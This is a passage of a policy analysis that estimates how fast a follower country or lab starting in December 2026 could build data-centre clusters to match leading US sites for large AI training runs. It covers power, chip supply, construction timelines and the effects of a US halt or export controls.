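At the recent rate, the capacity of the largest site would grow 11-fold in 24 months, so a copy of Colossus 2 finished in December 2028 would have less than a tenth of the record capacity. The growth rate is estimated from only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied their sizes and dates to reflect the uncertainty, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. At those rates, the copy would have between a fifth and a twenty-sixth of the record capacity.

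A follower would fall less far behind if it copied a leading site's electrical power rather than its chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for power has doubled only every ten months, which is about a fivefold increase in two years. The rest of the growth in computing capacity comes from better chips. A follower that took two years to match Colossus 2's power and installed the newest chips at the end would have about a fifth of the record capacity at that time.

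But the trend probably overstates the problem. It implies a site of 16 million H100e in December 2028, while the largest American site with a published projection for that time is in New Mexico, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million for it. Reaching 16 million with the same chips would take about 7 GW at one site. The copy of Colossus 2 would have 29% of the New Mexico site's capacity. Epoch AI also expects little growth beyond Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so the capacity a fast builder has to match will barely change before then.

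If the leading US labs stopped training but American construction continued, their best models would stay as they are, and the follower could match them using a cluster far smaller than the largest one. But the labs could later resume training on much larger clusters. Epoch AI expects one American site to have 3.5 million H100e by mid-November 2027. A lab that resumed training then could complete a 10^28 FLOP run there in 56 days, well before any follower that had started building in December 2026 could. The follower would gain a lead only if the stop lasted until about the middle of 2028. Continued American construction would also keep the queues for chips and turbines long.

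If construction stopped too, the record would stay near today's 1.5 million H100e, and a copy would match it whenever it was finished. The queues would also become much shorter, because American sites accounted for 78% of the computing capacity acquired in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia would have to find other buyers for the chips they would have bought. The 1.95 million H100e needed for a 100-day run of 10^28 FLOP equal about one month of Nvidia's expected 2026 shipments. A construction halt without export restrictions could speed up foreign clusters considerably. If the United States also cut off exports, a follower abroad would have to rely on chips already delivered or on Huawei.

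### A follower that starts in December 2026

The timeline below assumes the follower uses Rubin chips, trains in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, and has a model ready to train when the cluster is finished.

The fast case is based on Colossus 2, which had its first 240 MW running in eight months and more than 900 MW in 16. In this case, the 254 MW site takes nine months to build, and every cluster needs another month of testing. The slow case is based on slow builds abroad of roughly similar size. The smallest cluster takes 26 months, as at Ajman, the next takes 31, as at Horinger, and the larger ones take 33 to 48, based on Nusajaya. Testing adds another three months.

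| Run | IT power | Fast: cluster ready | Fast: run ends | Slow: cluster ready | Slow: run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 in 100 days | 34 MW | Sep 2027 | Dec 2027 | May 2029 | Aug 2029 |
| 10^27 in 100 days | 69 MW | Sep 2027 | Dec 2027 | Oct 2029 | Jan 2030 |
| 10^28 in 100 days | 690 MW | May 2028 | Aug 2028 | Mar 2031 | Jun 2031 |
| 10^28 in 270 days | 254 MW | Oct 2027 | Jun 2028 | Dec 2029 | Aug 2030 |

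In the fast case, clusters at the two lower thresholds take the same time to build because either fits in one large building. Choosing the lowest threshold would save money but hardly any time.

The follower finishes the 10^28 run sooner with the smaller cluster, which needs about 82,000 Rubins instead of 222,000. Training takes almost three times as long, but the time saved on construction more than makes up for it. The drawback is that the run has to continue through nine months of failures and possibly political pressure.

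The fast dates are close to the earliest physically possible, since they require an empty building, turbines and a chip allocation almost immediately. A well-connected Gulf project is the most likely to come near them, provided the US government approves the chips. If it took the 18 months projected for Stargate UAE's first phase, plus two months for testing, it would finish a 10^27 run around November 2028. A European project without an existing grid connection could miss even the slow dates.

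A Chinese follower would finish its building before it had enough chips. Suppose it received a quarter of Huawei's output from the start of 2028, when Epoch AI expects the supply of Chinese memory to be enough for about 1 million H100e a year. By about October 2028, it would have the 390,000 Ascend 950DTs needed for a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP, which could finish in early 2029. It would not have the 1.4 million needed for a nine-month run of 10^28 FLOP until late 2030, and that run would end in the second half of 2031. Doubling its share of Huawei's output would let the larger run end more than a year earlier, but constructing the building faster would make almost no difference.
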